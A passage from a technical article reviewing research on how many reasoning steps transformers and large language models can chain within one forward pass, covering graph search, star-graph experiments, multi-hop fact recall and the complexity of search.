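3. They do the same in the earlier layers, marking weights that affect either the answer or the important weights in the last layer.
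4. For every important weight, they find out which parts of the input it depends on. They replace one node's number with an unused number, or erase the information about one position, and check whether the attention score changes.
5. They work forwards from the input and keep only the steps that use information an earlier step could have delivered, and that lead to the answer.

The remaining diagram shows which token passed information to which, and when. Saparov and colleagues count an input as explained if, for every node on the path, an unbroken series of merges carries information from that node's token to the final answer. They applied this test to 2,000 inputs, 100 for each look-ahead. Path merging explained almost all of them in the trained networks, but not in an untrained network with random weights, so the method doesn't find merges everywhere.

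The evidence is stronger than a correlation because changing each step in the diagram changed the result. However, the method discards important attention steps that are neither merges nor copies from nodes connected to the start or goal. As Saparov and colleagues acknowledge, it could therefore miss other shortcuts that a network uses alongside path merging. The method is also too slow for large language models. For a six-layer network and a 128-token prompt, it takes about 98,000 forward passes per input for each feature altered.

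The diagrams also showed that the network often merged sets that weren't the largest available in that layer. This fits with the finding that a network trained only on look-aheads of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. Six layers of full doubling would cover 64 steps, but a network gets no benefit from making its merges as large as possible if its training chains are never longer than 12.

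### Larger graphs and larger networks

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks to search graphs of increasing size, using 236 million examples and 14 random initializations for each size. On small graphs, many runs reached 99.5% accuracy on the training data, but the share fell as the graphs grew, until almost no runs did. Depth can't be the main cause of this decline, because if each layer doubles the number of steps covered, eight layers can cover 256, far more than any path in these graphs.

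On graphs held at 31 nodes, larger networks were faster to reach a plateau at which they had learned only part of the task, but size made no clear difference to how much training they needed to get past it. A different way of encoding positions and a causal mask, both common in current language models, didn't help either. The results were similar when the graphs were rewritten as sentences with invented words, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and the networks had to give the next step of a proof.

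Saparov and colleagues infer that making transformers bigger won't give them robust search abilities. Their experiments support this for small networks with standard training, but it may not hold more generally. They lengthened the vectors but didn't add layers, so this comparison provides little evidence about depth. They also note that much larger networks might behave differently, and that training on easy graphs before hard ones, or reusing the same layers in a loop, might help.

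Letting the network write intermediate steps solved only part of the problem. In one version of the task, the network saw the nodes visited so far by a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before going back to try another, and predicted the next node. Three layers were enough for every graph size in the experiment, but learning still slowed as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but not less computation overall. A second version, which split each step into choosing a visited node and then one of its neighbours, gave similar results with four layers.

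### Climbing a tree one level per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a different algorithm in a network of similar size. Their network had six layers, one head per layer and a causal mask. The prompt listed the edges of a random binary tree with 16 nodes, then a leaf as the goal, and then the root. The network had to write the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

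The first move is the hardest, because the network must find which branch below the root leads to the goal. It does this by working up from the goal. In layer 1, the token for the lower end of each edge copies the upper end, so that it holds the whole edge, and the last position copies the goal. In layer 2, the last position finds the edge that ends at the goal and copies its upper end, the goal's parent. Each later layer climbs one more level. A network with L layers can therefore climb L − 1 edges, so six layers can climb five.

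Climbing the tree is easier than descending it because each node has only one parent but may have two children. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a mathematical analysis of the same kind of task, explains that finding the path from root to goal requires first finding the path from goal to root and then reversing it.

For goals more than five edges away, the network has two other mechanisms. It uses some prompt tokens, such as commas, as working memory, because they carry no information it still needs. Brinkmann and colleagues call these *register tokens*. Each one climbs from some other node and stores the stretch of path it covers. In the last two layers, the final position attaches these stretches to its own. If the final position has climbed from G through C to B, and a register token has climbed from B through E to A, one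 layer takes the final position from B to A.

The other mechanism is a rule of thumb that excludes some wrong moves but doesn't find the goal. If the goal is a leaf many steps away, the next node can't itself be a leaf. In the last two layers, each edge raises the score of its parent node and lowers the score of its child node, except that edges leaving the current node don't lower any scores. For most inner nodes the two effects roughly cancel, but the scores of leaves fall, and the scores of the current node's children rise if they have children of their own.

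### Three tests of the tree algorithm

Brinkmann and colleagues started from a hypothesis about the algorithm and tested each part of it.

The first test used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from the network's activations. A probe on the token at an edge's lower end scored 0.11 out of 1 at identifying the edge before layer 1, and 1.00 after it. Probes also recovered the stretches of path from the register tokens after layer 4 (0.93) and the children of the current node after layer 6 (0.98). A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it.

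The second test, *causal scrubbing*, checks whether a head does only what the hypothesis says. Suppose two different trees have the same node two edges above the goal. If the head in layer 3 only finds that node, you can replace its output on the first tree with its output on the second, and the answer shouldn't change. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance under such replacements. For longer paths, the hypothesis still held for the heads in the first four layers, but replacing the outputs of the last two layers made the network confidently wrong, as you would expect if those layers attach stretches of path instead of climbing.

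In the third test, they replaced the activations of the register tokens after layer 4 with activations from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a significant effect beyond that. So the stretches of path matter when the goal is too far away to reach by climbing alone. However, these stretches didn't account for all of the network's predictions on long paths. The rule of thumb explains some of the rest.

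The analysis covers one network, and only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the training data listed edges in random order. Brinkmann and colleagues report that a preliminary look at other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different register tokens. The prompts also used separate tokens for the upper and lower ends of edges, which natural language doesn't have.

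### Linear, quadratic or exponential growth

The algorithm a network uses determines how much an extra layer increases the solvable path length. The layer adds one hop if the network advances one hop per layer, and doubles the path length if the network doubles its jumps at each layer.

The tree network's longer paths point to a case in between. Suppose many positions each build a stretch of path, one hop per layer, and the last position then attaches one stretch per layer to its own. With three layers for building and two for attaching, the last position builds three hops and adds three more in each attaching layer, for a total of nine. With L layers, the best split covers about (L/2)² hops, so the path length grows with the square of the depth. The table gives the longest chain for each strategy, assuming layer 1 only copies neighbouring tokens.

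| Layers | One hop per layer | Build stretches, then attach them | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| 8 | 7 | 16 | 64 |
| 12 | 11 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 31 | 256 | about 1 billion |

At four layers the strategies solve paths of nearly the same length, so experiments on very shallow networks can't distinguish them. Going from six layers to eight would add 2, 7 or 48 hops, depending on the strategy. The strategy that adds 7 would also produce the near-quadratic growth that He and colleagues measured on A5. This is only a possible explanation, because other algorithms could produce the same growth, and the tracked prefix measures how far a network gets but not how it gets there.

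The order of the facts in the prompt probably affects which strategy a network can learn, because a causal mask prevents a token from following a pointer to a later position. The k-hop task has no such pointers. In the tree prompts that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed, the edges are listed from the leaves to the root, so a token that holds an edge can't read the next edge up. Only positions near the end of the list or after it can follow the chain, which would explain why the network depends on a few register tokens. The network that learned path merging had no mask, so the order of the edges didn't matter.

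Training data matters too, as the switch from doubling to one hop per layer with 1,000 sequences shows. The length of the training chains also matters. If six layers can solve nearly every example by climbing one level at a time, training puts little pressure on the network to learn a faster method, and it may then fail on longer chains that its depth would allow.

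## How many steps do language models chain without writing them down?

A small transformer can learn to search 20 steps ahead in one forward pass if it trains on a balanced mixture of short and long searches. Xu and colleagues asked how many steps ahead models can learn to search when every training example instead needs the same number of steps and the only feedback is on the final answer. They tested networks trained from scratch, open language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

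### The star-graph task

The task uses star graphs like those in Saparov and colleagues' training data, with separate branches of equal length extending from a source node. The prompt lists the edges in random order, with random numbers as node names, and then gives the source and the target, which is the last node of one branch. The model must name the first node after the source on the path to the target.

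For example, the edges might be 1–8, 9–2, 5–7, 4–9, 2–5 and 7–1, with source 5 and target 4. Node 4 connects to 9, 9 connects to 2, and 2 connects to the source, so the answer is 2. The source's other neighbour is 7, which leads to 1 and then 8. Nothing near the source distinguishes 2 from 7, because each has two edges and each branch has three nodes. A model that has learned only to name some neighbour of the source is right 1/k of the time on a graph with k branches.

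Xu and colleagues measure path length by m, the number of nodes in each branch, and call this the number of latent steps. They start at m = 3 because at m = 2 the answer is the target's neighbour, which a single look-up finds. Their count includes the last edge, which leads to the source, but tracing the path from the target back to the answer takes only m − 1 hops. Three latent steps on this task therefore correspond to two hops in a pointer chain.

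### Training and the test for success

Xu and colleagues trained each model on graphs with one fixed branch length, m, and one fixed number of branches (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10). They began at m = 3 and moved on to the next length only if the model succeeded at the current one. Each time they started again from the original weights, so no model trained on short branches before long ones.

Guesses are right more often when there are fewer branches, so they converted accuracy into a skill score, (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where k is the number of branches. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and about 0.67 with ten. A model passes at a given length if its skill is detectably above zero for at least one of the five branch numbers. They set the threshold so that guessing would pass any given comparison no more than 1 time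 in 100,000.

This test is lenient, since a model can pass while getting most answers wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 each answered 100 questions per setting. A model needs 26 correct answers to pass with ten branches but 72 with two, so a small real ability could go undetected in that setting.

### Three to seven steps

| Model | Training examples per setting | Longest path after training | Longest path with three solved examples in the prompt |
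|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer network from scratch | 100,000 | 3 | – |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | – |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 7 |

The eight-layer network solved three-step graphs with up to five branches perfectly but did no better than guessing at four steps. Networks with 16 and 32 layers also failed at four steps. More attention heads and longer vectors didn't help, and the largest settings made some of the three-step results worse.

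Pretrained language models handled more branches than the small network, but only slightly longer paths. Qwen 2.5-7B solved three-step graphs with ten branches, which the small network couldn't, but it also failed at four steps. Graph size doesn't explain these failures, because GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes (31 nodes) but failed on graphs with two branches of six (13 nodes).

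OpenAI doesn't offer public fine-tuning of GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues prompted it with its reasoning setting turned off. The model reached five steps without examples and seven with three solved examples in the prompt. With examples, its average skill fell gradually from 0.99 at four steps to 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six, and at eight steps it was indistinguishable from guessing.

The trained models, by contrast, mostly went from near-perfect accuracy to guessing when the task required one more inference step. Their training curves show why. A model first learns to name any neighbour of the source. It then either jumps to near-perfect accuracy or starts memorising the training graphs, which doesn't help on new ones.

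Results at the longest lengths were also inconsistent. Qwen 3-32B solved five-step graphs with four or five branches almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing with two, three or ten. GPT-4o solved five-step graphs with every number of branches except four. There is no obvious reason why two branches should be harder than five, so part of the difference may be luck in training. Xu and colleagues give only one score per setting, so their results don't show how much the outcome varies from run to run.

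### How the networks find the answer

To investigate the small network's strategy, Xu and colleagues calculated the *backtracking ratio*, the share of the last token's attention to edges that falls on the path between target and source. If the token spread its attention evenly over k branches, the ratio would be 1/k.

In the networks that failed at four steps, the ratio was almost exactly 1/k for k branches (0.34 with three, 0.20 with five and 0.10 with ten). It was substantially higher in the networks that succeeded at three steps with three or more branches. In the attention maps for four and five branches, the shallower layers attend to the target, and deeper layers attend to edges progressively closer to the source. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network worked in the same direction, upwards from the goal.

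With two branches, the ratio stayed near one half even in the network that succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network could follow one branch from the source and choose the other if the first doesn't end at the target.

This evidence is weaker than the tests on the tree network. Xu and colleagues didn't change any attention weights to see whether the answer depends on them. They also looked only at the last token, so they would have missed computation at other positions, such as assembling parts of a path at edge tokens in advance.

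The language models' mistakes also point to backtracking. Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on paths longer than those in training and classified the wrong answers by their position in the graph. Many were nodes on the correct branch but too close to the target, as if the model had started from the target and stopped too early. For Qwen 2.5-7B, these made up 95% of all errors. Models that never did better than guessing didn't make this mistake.

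Xu and colleagues conclude that such a model finds the right branch but can't complete all the steps. Qwen 2.5-7B may instead have learned to go back exactly two hops from the target, since it trained only on three-step paths, where the answer is always two hops away. On longer paths, that strategy would also produce a node on the correct branch. It can't explain the larger models' results, because they also solved paths shorter than those they trained on.

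### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

Fine-tuned models could solve longer paths at test time than they could learn from training on paths of that length. Qwen 3-32B, trained only on five-step graphs, beat guessing at eight steps, but it learned nothing useful when trained on six-step graphs. Xu and colleagues give eight as the overall maximum, but they also report in their results section that GPT-4o succeeded four steps beyond its training length of five, which would be nine.

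They distinguish discovering a strategy during training from executing it afterwards. Backtracking repeats the same operation, so a model that can do five steps only needs to repeat it more times to do eight. Discovery is harder because the feedback is all-or-nothing. Suppose a network has learned to go back two hops when the path requires four. It still can't tell which neighbour of the source is right, so its answers don't improve, and training gets almost no signal that it has made progress.

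Written steps remove this obstacle. When Xu and colleagues trained the models to write the path from the target back to the answer, they learned to do so within about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect on 20-step paths, the longest in the experiment. Each written node gives the model separate feedback on one hop.

They also used written steps to teach the small network to work without them. They first trained it to write the whole path, then removed the written nodes one at a time, starting with the first, until only the answer remained. After this, the eight-layer network solved two-branch graphs of up to six steps in a single pass, twice the length it had learned from answers alone. Eight layers are therefore enough for six steps in the simplest graphs. The method failed on graphs with more than two branches once the path exceeded three steps.

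### Earlier failures on the same task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced the star-graph task and reported that transformers failed completely at it. They trained their networks to write the whole path from the source outwards. During training, a model is given the correct beginning of the answer when it predicts the next token, so after the first node it can find each node by looking for the edge that starts with the previous one. They call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Only the first node requires looking ahead. They argue that predicting the later nodes could have taught the network about the path's structure, but the cheat makes those predictions too easy.

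*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) repeats the experiment with six-layer networks and two million training graphs. None of 11 runs succeeded for any number of branches from two to five. Training on the first node alone gave the same result, so the cheat isn't the direct cause of the failure. Without useful feedback from the later nodes, the network has only the final answer to learn from, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

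Part of the difficulty came from the order of the prompt. When Frydenlund kept the edges of each branch together and in order and shuffled only the branches, all 11 runs succeeded with two branches, but only 36% did with three and 9% with four or five. When he also put the question before the graph, every run succeeded. With the edges shuffled, putting the question first made no difference, and neither did removing the causal mask from the part of the network that reads the prompt.

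The two groups count path length differently. Frydenlund counts the source as part of a branch, so his five-node branches, taken from Bachmann and Nagarajan, have m = 4 in Xu and colleagues' terms. Xu and colleagues' small network succeeded at three steps and failed at four, so their result agrees with the complete failure in the earlier work.

The kind of feedback a network gets in training also matters at that length. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), networks trained to predict only the next token failed on star graphs with two paths of five nodes, but networks trained to predict several future tokens at once succeeded. Having to predict the end of the path along with its first node gives a network feedback that next-token training doesn't provide.

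### Why mixed training reaches further

Xu and colleagues think Saparov and colleagues' network could do much longer searches because it trained on a mix of easy and hard examples. Short searches give useful feedback early in training, and once a network can do them, each longer search needs only a little more of the same computation.

This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested it in isolation. Saparov and colleagues' network also had no causal mask and trained on thousands of times as many graphs as Xu and colleagues' network. Xu and colleagues' network saw each of its 100,000 graphs up to 500 times. Training it on mixed lengths would have separated the effect of the mixture from that of the extra data, but Xu and colleagues didn't do this.

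Other work suggests that training data also limits how many hops a model can learn. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* trained small GPT-2-style models on questions with two, three and four hops. The models could learn all three lengths without written steps, but they needed exponentially more training examples as the number of hops grew. The number of layers they needed grew linearly with the number of hops, much faster than pointer doubling would require. If each additional hop multiplies the data requirement, a fixed training set will abruptly limit the number of hops a model can learn, even when its architecture could handle more.

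### Chains of remembered facts

In a star graph, all the information is in the prompt. Many everyday questions instead require a model to recall one fact and use it to recall another. Tests of this ability must account for the fact that a model may have seen the first and last items together in its training text, which would let it skip the step between them.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this by training GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on invented facts. Both models could answer two-hop questions about these facts if they wrote down their reasoning. Without writing it down, they succeeded only if the two facts had appeared together in training or were both in the prompt.

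How well language models chain real facts without writing out the steps depends on the kind of fact. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* tests models on two-hop questions, excluding those whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the two facts correctly 80% of the time when the unwritten middle answer was a country and 5% of the time when it was a year.

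Having the facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee success either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could follow a link from one person to another and then give a birth year stated in the same text. With three people to choose from, guessing is right 33.3% of the time, and almost every model scored within five percentage points of that. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, but they lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. The models had only general pretraining, with no later training on answering questions.

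### Newer models with reasoning switched off

Later commercial models do much better on chained look-ups. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to follow entries through tables in the prompt, where each hop needs only an exact text match. With the question and tables repeated in the prompt, it was perfect at two and three hops and over 75% accurate at four. Repetition probably helps because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, but tokens in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, including facts that originally came after them.

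The same post revisits a prediction that Leo Gao made in January 2023. He expected future models to keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning, and proposed testing this by asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The question involves two recalls and an addition, but it needs only two sequential steps because a model can recall both numbers in parallel before adding them.

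GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went further. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives results for 37 sets of tasks without written reasoning. On 1,000 N-hop look-up questions, GPT-5.5 was 63% accurate and Astra was 100% accurate. The longest chains had ten hops, so Astra can chain at least ten on this task. The testers set reasoning effort to "low", and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens.

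That work mainly estimated a *time horizon*, here the time people need for tasks that a model gets right half the time. The estimate for Astra is between 8 minutes and an hour, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra's estimate depends on a strong assumption. Because Astra was nearly perfect on ten of the task sets, the testers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that it would fail all of them. A time horizon also doesn't translate into a number of hops. Astra was perfect on ten-hop look-ups, which people find easy but slow, but solved only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen number puzzles.

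In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani tested chains of remembered facts. He wrote 24 questions and put each to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at least 20 times. The questions in one group all end with the same three steps: find the inventor a capital's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. They differ in how many steps it takes to find the capital. The table counts each look-up as one step.

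| The question identifies the capital by | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| its name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| its place on a named river | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| its place on the river through a named city | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| its place on the river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly obscure, and Sol's at two to three. He describes the test as unsystematic and suspects that the hop counts in his charts are off by one. He invented many of the questions himself, so he thinks it unlikely that Astra had seen them in training. But models may be able to skip some steps. On a different question, replacing "sake" with a description of Japan's flag and national drink made the chain longer, but Astra still answered correctly every time, possibly because it went straight from the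 country to the answer of a later step.

### Comparing the counts

The figures for different models come from different tasks and different standards of success.

| Model | Task | Longest chain | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | star graph | 7 steps, or 6 hops | detectably above guessing |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | look-ups in tables, repeated prompt | 4 hops | over 75% correct |
| GPT-6 Astra | N-hop look-up | at least 10 hops | 100% correct |
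| GPT-5.6 Sol | remembered facts | 2 to 3 hops | one tester's estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | remembered facts | 4 to 5 hops | one tester's estimate |

The accuracy behind each hop count matters as much as the count itself. GPT-5.4 could have passed at seven steps while getting most answers wrong, whereas Astra had a perfect score at ten hops, so the gap between them is larger than the difference in hop counts. The tasks also differ in difficulty per hop. In a table look-up like the one for Opus 4.5, each entry leads to one other entry. In a star graph, a node in the middle of a branch appears in two edges, and the model must avoid going back along the edge it came from. The graph's edges are also in random order, so the causal mask will often block the next step.

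The star-graph experiments tested models only up to GPT-5.4. Xu and colleagues argued that the limit is unlikely to disappear abruptly in the strongest models, and they see it as support for overseeing models through their written reasoning. Astra's perfect score on look-ups weakens that argument, since GPT-5.5 still got more than a third of those questions wrong. The score doesn't refute the finding about discovery, because it doesn't show how Astra acquired the ability or whether it could discover a new strategy of the same length from final answers alone.

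### Do prompted tests underestimate the models?

Xu and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's seven steps as a lower bound. For every model they could both prompt and train, training did at least as well as prompting but never better by more than one step, so they treat prompting as a reasonable substitute for training.

Their own results for GPT-4o suggest a larger gap in execution. It managed only four steps with examples in the prompt, but beat guessing at eight or more after training on 100 five-step graphs. Prompting therefore showed at most half of the path length GPT-4o could handle after a little training. GPT-5.4's limit for execution may also be well above seven steps, but no one outside OpenAI can check by fine-tuning it.

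Small changes in the prompt can also affect the results. Adding three solved examples let GPT-5.4 chain two more steps, and the results for Opus 4.5 depended on repeating the tables. A failure with one prompt is therefore only weak evidence of a limit. Qwen 2.5-7B kept writing out its reasoning despite instructions not to, so Xu and colleagues left it out of the prompted tests.

### Are star graphs a special case?

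Xu and colleagues chose star graphs because they give no partial credit and contain no useful hints. They acknowledge that tasks such as proving theorems or writing code give more feedback along the way and may be easier to learn. Ordinary training text also mixes short and long chains of reasoning, much like Saparov and colleagues' examples. The limit of three to five steps may therefore apply mainly to models trained on a single hard problem type, and less to models trained broadly.

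Tests with remembered facts showed limits outside star graphs, some at only two hops, but these limits probably have a different cause. In a star graph, the model can read every edge at any layer, whereas a fact stored in the weights is available only in the layers that store it. If the model finds the answer to the first hop after the layers that store the second fact, it can't use that answer to retrieve the fact.

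### Can we calculate steps per layer?

For most of the strongest models, we can't link the number of steps to depth. OpenAI, for example, hasn't published the number of layers in GPT-4o or GPT-5.4, so we can't tell whether the increase from five to seven steps came from more depth, better training or something else.

Among models whose number of layers is known, that number doesn't predict how many steps they learn. The network trained from scratch learned three steps with 8, 16 or 32 layers. Qwen 2.5-7B learned three with 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5-32B learned four with 64. These results range from about 3 to 16 layers per step. A network that went back one edge per layer could cover more than 20 steps with 28 layers, so these models stopped far short of what their depth allows.

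Even the meaning of "number of layers" is uncertain for Astra. Raschka, who writes a machine learning newsletter, discusses rumours that it is a looped transformer, which reuses the same layers. Subramani suspects that looping explains its results, although he estimates that Astra's total depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In a looped network, the answer to one hop can return to the early layers, which can use it to retrieve another fact they store. The answer returns as a full vector, which holds far more information than a single written token. To test this idea, researchers would need to know how many times Astra repeats its layers, or compare looped and ordinary networks of equal total depth on the same chains.

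## What do the limits mean for search inside one forward pass?

In a chain of look-ups, each step leads to exactly one place. Planning a route or playing chess involves choices, and the cost of a bad choice may appear only many steps later. People call all of this search, but the word covers three computations that need very different depths:

- *Following a chain.* Each node has one successor, and the task is to find where k hops lead.
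- *Reachability.* A node can have several successors, and the task is to find whether any path leads from the start to the goal.
- *Choosing a move when an opponent or chance also moves.* The task is to find the choice that works whatever the opponent does, or that works best on average.

For example, suppose you can move from A to B or C. From B, your opponent can move to D, where you win, or to E, where you lose. From C, your opponent can move to F or G, and you win at both. Reachability doesn't distinguish B from C, because a path leads from each to a win. Against an opponent, only C guarantees a win. If a coin toss decides the second move instead, you win half the time from B and always from C.

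### Why reachability compresses

Merrill and Sabharwal's network for directed graphs doubles the path length it covers in each round. This method is called *repeated squaring*, because each round multiplies the table of connections between pairs of nodes by itself. It works on graphs that branch, because two shorter paths can be joined through any one suitable middle node. For a graph with n nodes, the table has n² entries however long the paths are. With 100 nodes, that is 10,000 entries, and seven rounds cover every path that doesn't repeat a node.

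Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers of logarithmic depth can solve this problem, while circuits of logarithmic depth with two-input gates can't unless NC1 = NL. They differ in how they check the middle nodes. An attention layer can average over all n candidates at once, but two-input gates need about log₂ n steps in each round to combine n results.

Squaring also works when each edge has a reward and the task is to find the path with the highest total. Each entry then stores the best total so far, and each round compares the sums through every possible middle node.

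### Opponents and chance

Repeated squaring fails for games because the opponent's replies help determine where the first half of the play ends. In the example, you can force play into {F, G} by moving to C, but you can't choose which one. To combine two short plans into a longer one, a network would need to store which *sets* of positions a player can force, and 20 positions have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets.

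The usual method starts by marking the positions where you have won, then works backwards. In each round, it marks a position on your turn if at least one move leads to a marked position, and a position on your opponent's turn if every move does. After ten rounds, it has marked every position from which you can force a win within ten moves, counting both players' moves. A round takes a layer or two, so the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the number of moves.

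Complexity theorists call the underlying problem *alternating reachability*. *Dynamic Complexity of the Dyck Reachability* (2016) explains that it is equivalent to finding the winning positions in a two-player game and is P-complete. Any problem that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time therefore translates into such a game. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) explains that P-complete problems appear to lack highly parallel solutions. A transformer of logarithmic depth and polynomial size that solved these games would give every problem in P a highly parallel solution, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

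The conjecture rules out only depths that grow no faster than some fixed power of log n, where n is the number of positions. It doesn't imply that the depth has to be proportional to the number of moves.

Chance causes similar difficulties. In a *Markov decision process*, the current state and the action you choose at each step determine a reward and the probabilities of the next state. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves that finding the best policy is P-complete, whether the process runs for a fixed number of steps or forever. Without chance, the same problems have very fast parallel solutions, as the squaring method with rewards suggests. If you can see only part of the state, the problem becomes complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which contains P and is probably much larger.

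These results concern exact answers, and approximate planning can be much shallower. Suppose each reward counts 10% less for every step you have to wait. Rewards more than 50 steps away then make up about 0.5% of the total weight, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. Fifty rounds of working backwards are therefore enough for a nearly optimal value, however many states there are.

*Solving h horizon stationary markov decision problems* (2019) shows that a sequential program can find an almost optimal plan for H steps in time that grows only with log H, if the rules stay the same at every step. This result doesn't give the depth of a parallel program.

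Running times also rank the problems differently. According to *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022), ordinary graphs are the easiest case. Markov decision processes are harder than games for reaching a single goal, but easier for reaching several goals in sequence.

### The cost of breadth

A ten-move game with three options at each move has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible endings, or *leaves*. A network that searches the whole tree in one pass has to represent all of them in parallel before it can compare any.

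Comparing the 59,049 (3¹⁰) leaves takes ten rounds, one for each move, so the depth is logarithmic in the size of the tree but proportional to the number of moves. A wide network can reduce the number of rounds by a constant factor. If a token position collects the results of 81 leaves, its MLP can evaluate four moves at once, because 3⁴ = 81. But if TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed number of layers can evaluate trees of every depth, because a game tree with only wins and losses is a Boolean formula, and evaluating Boolean formulas is NC1-complete.

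In a full search of a game tree, a network runs out of space long before it runs out of layers, because an extra move adds at most one round but triples the number of leaves. With one token per leaf, a prompt of 256,000 tokens has room for 11 moves (177,147 leaves) but not for 12 (531,441). If each layer handled one move, 20 layers would be enough for a 20-move game, but its tree has about 3.5 billion leaves.

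A search that runs step by step needs much less space, because it only has to store the line of play it is exploring. It can also use early results to save work. *Alpha-beta pruning*, a standard method in chess programs, skips moves that can't affect the result. With the best ordering of moves, it evaluates 485 of the 59,049 leaves. A parallel search can't do this, because it evaluates all the leaves before any result is available.

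A broad search takes less storage when many lines of play lead to the same position, because the network can store that position once. The table compares the four cases.

| Task | Depth of the known method | What the network holds in parallel | What rules out a much smaller depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow k hops | order of log k | one address per position | cycles conjecture |
| Reachability among n nodes | order of log n | one entry per pair of nodes | TC0 ≠ NL rules out constant depth |
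| Evaluate a complete game tree | one round per move | every leaf | TC0 ≠ NC1 rules out constant depth |
| Find winning positions among n positions | one round per move | one entry per position | the belief that P-complete problems lack highly parallel solutions |

### Depth-first search with two layers

A language model can spread a search over many forward passes by writing down each step. Ma and Sojoudi studied how many layers this takes for *depth-first search* on a directed graph, which moves from the current node to an unvisited neighbour and goes back one node when there is none left. The prompt lists the edges, then gives the target and the starting node. The model writes one node per forward pass until it reaches the target or has explored every branch and returned to the start.

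A single layer is very inefficient at this. Each edge appears in the prompt as a source token followed by a target token. When the last position attends to the target tokens in layer 1, their representations don't yet contain information about their sources, so it can't select the target that belongs to the current node and has to collect information about almost all of them. Ma and Sojoudi proved that the width H × d × p then has to grow with the number of edges, even if the current node has only one outgoing edge and the model just has to output that edge's target. In a dense graph with N nodes, the number of edges grows as N².

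With two layers, a width of order N log N is enough. For 1,000 nodes, N log₂ N is about 10,000, compared with a million for N², ignoring constant factors. The width can't be much smaller, because the model has to distinguish 2ᴺ possible sets of visited nodes, which takes N bits.

In layer 1, each token copies the token before it, so an edge's target token holds the whole edge. In layer 2, two attention heads score the possible next nodes:

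- The forward head gives 2 points to every node that an edge from the current node leads to, and subtracts at least 2 points from every node that already appears in the written search.
- The backtracking head gives 1 point to the node from which the search first entered the current one. Side trips to other neighbours cancel out, because each appears once as a departure and once as a return.

An unvisited neighbour therefore scores 2, the previous node scores 1 and everything else scores 0 or less. The network moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise goes back to the previous node.

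The second layer offers an advantage in width, but not in parameter count or running time. Ma and Sojoudi note that the weight matrices have on the order of N² entries with one layer or two.

They also proved that training can find this solution, though under restrictive conditions. They fixed the first layer and trained part of the second on a single graph shape with randomly relabelled nodes. The trained network generalises to every graph with the same number of nodes. In an experiment with 16 nodes, they tested 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs. The network learned most states early and eventually got them all right. The hardest were those where an edge also led back to the previous node.

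### Looking further ahead at each step

Depth-first search with two layers can't distinguish a neighbour that leads to the target from one that leads to a dead end. Ma and Sojoudi showed that extra layers can provide this information. Before each move, their network looks ahead L edges, a distance called the *look-ahead horizon*. If any unvisited neighbour can reach the target in at most L − 1 edges, the network moves to the lowest-numbered one that can. Otherwise, it makes an ordinary depth-first move.

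With k layers, where k is at least 3, the horizon is 1 + 2^(k−3). The layers divide the work as follows:

1. Layer 1 copies neighbouring tokens.
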